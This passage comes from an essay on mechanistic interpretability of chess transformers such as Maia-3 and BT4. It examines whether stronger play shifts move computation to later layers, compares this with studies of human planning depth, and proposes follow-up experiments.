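BT4 offers some indirect support for Griffiths. One of its features in layer 1 responds to squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one, and another in layer 3 responds when a check would make a player lose a rook or queen. Simple rules describing these tactics hold for 67 and 72 per cent of the squares where the features are active. However, the features are active on only 10 to 12 per cent of the squares that fit the rules, so BT4 may detect only some cases this early. There is also no weaker version of BT4 to compare it with.

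### Planning depth in people

Litman's comparison with human planning relies on a study of a different game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has simple rules but about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

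The researchers fitted a search model to each player's moves. The model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and giving each a weight. It then explores the continuations that score best and drops the poor ones, ignoring some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. Planning depth is the length of the best line in the resulting tree, counting both players' moves. In games between people, the model predicted 41 per cent of moves it had not been fitted to.

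Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their planning depth rose by about one move from the first session to the last, and their strength rose by 90 ± 26 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Slightly worse pattern weights lowered their strength by 6.6 points, which leaves about 15 points of the gain unexplained. Planning depth also increased among 1,000 users of a mobile version over their first 100 games.

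Planning therefore accounts for 40 per cent of the laboratory gain, less than attention, which here means noticing what is on the board and is unrelated to attention heads. Attention may be the better comparison for Maia-3. A royal fork wins the queen within three half-moves, and the estimated planning depth in the first session was already about five. The games differ, but a beginner who misses a fork may well have overlooked a piece rather than stopped planning too soon. If Maia-3 imitates such oversights at low ratings by giving the fork less weight, the growth of L5H2 would match a fall in oversights at least as well as an increase in planning.

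Depth in moves also differs from the number of computing steps, even in the model of human play. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reuses that model with the average amount of search estimated for the players. The model expands its tree 636 times, one position after another, to reach a depth of about five moves.

Deeper planning didn't always produce better play. In another experiment, people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned roughly 0.6 moves deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, but their Elo ratings didn't improve. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns with more time, which cancelled out the benefit of planning deeper.

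*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, places it in an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in the game. They suggest that better recognition lets people evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further ahead. This explanation is closer to Griffiths's expectation than to Litman's measurement, because faster recognition leaves time for further work.

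### Why depth can't rank two networks

Two networks that play identically can have different relative depths. Suppose an eight-layer network has a centre of mass of 3.5 for some move, which is 50 per cent of the way from layer 0 to layer 7. Adding a ninth layer that outputs only zeros leaves the stream, and therefore the network's play, unchanged. If the new layer comes at the start, every other layer's number goes up by one and the centre becomes 4.5, or 56 per cent of the way from layer 0 to layer 8. If it comes at the end, the centre stays at 3.5, which is now only 44 per cent of the way.

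Real networks contain layers that have little effect, though none are completely idle, and where these layers are depends on training. The protein models that process all tokens at once have one group of them near the start and another near the end. A network with weak early layers would have a later centre of mass than one with weak late layers, regardless of which played better.

The centre of mass can be used to compare two settings of one network, on the same boards and for the same moves. It is a poor measure of strength even within Maia-3, since it hardly moves for the pawn fork between ratings of 2400 and 2500. Late layers can also make a decision worse, as in the puzzles that Leela solves at an earlier layer but gets wrong in its final output.

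### Circuits at different ratings

Interpretability researchers try to find circuits, groups of components that together carry out a particular task. If someone had studied knight forks in Maia-3 only at a rating of 700, they would have found head L2H8 and might have ignored heads L5H2 and L7H12, which matter much more at 2500. Litman concludes that a circuit found under one condition may be in a different place under another. He leaves for future work the question of whether a language model's reasoning-effort setting has a similar effect.

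His earlier work on L5H5, a head in the smallest Maia-3, has this limitation because he studied the head only at a rating of 2700. It also shows how easy it is to mislabel a head. L5H5 has no particular connection with L5H2 in the larger version, because the two networks were trained separately.

Litman began with the logit lens and found that in about 92 per cent of positions, the knight fork's logit first crossed a fixed level right after the attention part of layer 5, compared with 18 per cent for the second-best move. The fork's figure fell to about 70 per cent with the queen removed, to 32 per cent with the king moved out of check, and to 6 per cent with both changes. Together with the ablation results, this made attention head L5H5 look like a fork detector.

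But every target in these tests was a knight move, and pawn forks did not depend on the head. Litman also tested knight moves that attack a piece without really threatening it, for example because the piece can move away. The head lowered the logit of such moves by 0.56 when they attacked a queen and by 0.13 when they attacked a rook. It had no clear effect when they attacked a bishop and slightly raised the logit when they attacked a pawn. It raised the logit of a knight move with a real threat to the queen by 1.13, and that of a royal fork on a similar board by 2.01.

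These results support Litman's conclusion that L5H5 grades knight moves and mainly suppresses pointless ones. But L5H5 supports a royal fork much more strongly than it suppresses any move he measured, so "mainly suppresses" describes the many ordinary knight moves better than the rare forks.

The evidence for suppression may be biased, because Litman chose the pointless moves partly by their low rank in the network's own policy. L5H5 helps determine that rank, so moves that it suppresses were more likely to be chosen. Choosing the moves with a separate engine would avoid this problem. Repeating the test at low ratings would also be informative, because beginners play pointless knight moves, and a network that imitates them should suppress such moves less.

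Feature-level tracing can go further than removing whole heads, because it can follow a particular mistake back to its source. In the position where the queen can give mate on h7, BT4 gives the winning move a probability of only 29 per cent and a pawn capture 36 per cent. Taking White's pawn off g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, raises the winning move to 92 per cent. Leaving the pawn there but removing one layer 0 feature that marks it has almost the same effect, raising the winning move to 91 per cent. Lin and colleagues trace the mistake to the network giving too much weight to its defensive position. Here the error starts in the first layer, far from the layers that finally determine the move.

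Their results also suggest that the circuit for one move reveals little about the circuits for rival moves. BT4's two leading moves share only about 13 of their 100 most influential features, and about 3 when the network rates one move far above the other. These findings are limited because they come from one network, many features remain hard to interpret, and the substitutes reproduce the original computation imperfectly. The worst substitute captures a little over 60 per cent of the variation in a component's output.

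A shift towards later layers might also make strong play harder to understand in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes to detect six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and a knight on a strong outpost, in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. Their best type of probe was around 80 to 85 per cent accurate for well-defined concepts in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15.

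Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between strong play and human-like concepts. Their evidence is narrower, because they compared layers of one network rather than stronger networks with weaker ones, and they probed only layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Two of their three kinds of probe read a single token, the one the network uses to score the move. Late in the network, this token may contain mostly the score, while information about the centre or the outpost remains in other tokens. The third kind of probe read all the tokens and also lost accuracy with depth, but it was much less accurate overall. In AlphaZero, by contrast, the bishop pair was most readable in the middle and late layers. The results don't show that L5H2 or L7H12 must be hard to interpret, especially since Maia-3 learned to predict human moves.

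### A test plan

The first tests below are those that could most quickly change how we interpret Litman's result. Every run should save all the logits so that later analyses don't require running the model again.

1. Replace the rating with a random input direction of equal length. The experimenter would start at 700 and move the input as far as Litman's sweep does, but in about 20 random directions, matching the lengths after the linear map that feeds layer 0, because that map may shrink some directions more than others. If the knight fork's centre again moves by almost a layer, the shift is a general response to a changed input and tells nothing about skill. If it stays put or moves either way at random, the skill direction matters. A third possibility is that random directions reproduce only the shift of 0.2 to 0.3 layers seen in blunders, which would leave the fork's extra shift as the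 part that needs explaining. The network's moves should remain sensible throughout, since a random vector could simply damage its play.

2. Include the MLPs, with a centre of mass of their own. Removing an MLP affects every square and may have a much larger effect than removing one head, so a combined average could hide what the heads do. If both centres move later, the shift extends to most of the network. If only the heads' centre moves, the MLPs may recognise forks in the same layers at every rating, while late heads pass on more of the result.

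3. Measure logit differences between the fork and a fixed alternative. If the shift survives, the late heads increasingly affect which of the two moves the network prefers. If it disappears, much of the late mass came from changes common to both moves.

4. Repeat the sweep with mean ablation, using an average taken at the same rating. A smaller shift would mean that some late heads add a nearly constant output that grows with the rating, whatever the position. If the shift stays the same, those heads carry more information about the particular board. The path-blocking test is worth running at this point, on the late heads whose effects have held up.

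5. Compare several model sizes. The existing versions of Maia-3 can show only whether the shift depends on width, so researchers would also need to train versions with 4, 8 and 16 layers, each several times. If the knight's shift stays near 0.9 layers, stronger play probably needs about one extra step. If it grows with the stack, the network is probably spreading the same work over more layers.

6. Try another game. The four-in-a-row game is a good candidate because it already has a measure of human planning and a mobile dataset with 1.2 million users. Researchers could train a transformer on these games with the player's rating as an input, then repeat the sweep. They could also train a version that receives each player's estimated planning depth and rate of oversights as separate inputs. If the centre of mass moves later only when planning depth increases, the comparison with human planning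 would have real support. If it moves just as far when the rate of oversights falls, later layers reflect better play in general. And if neither input moves it, the shift in Maia-3 may depend on something specific to chess or to that network.
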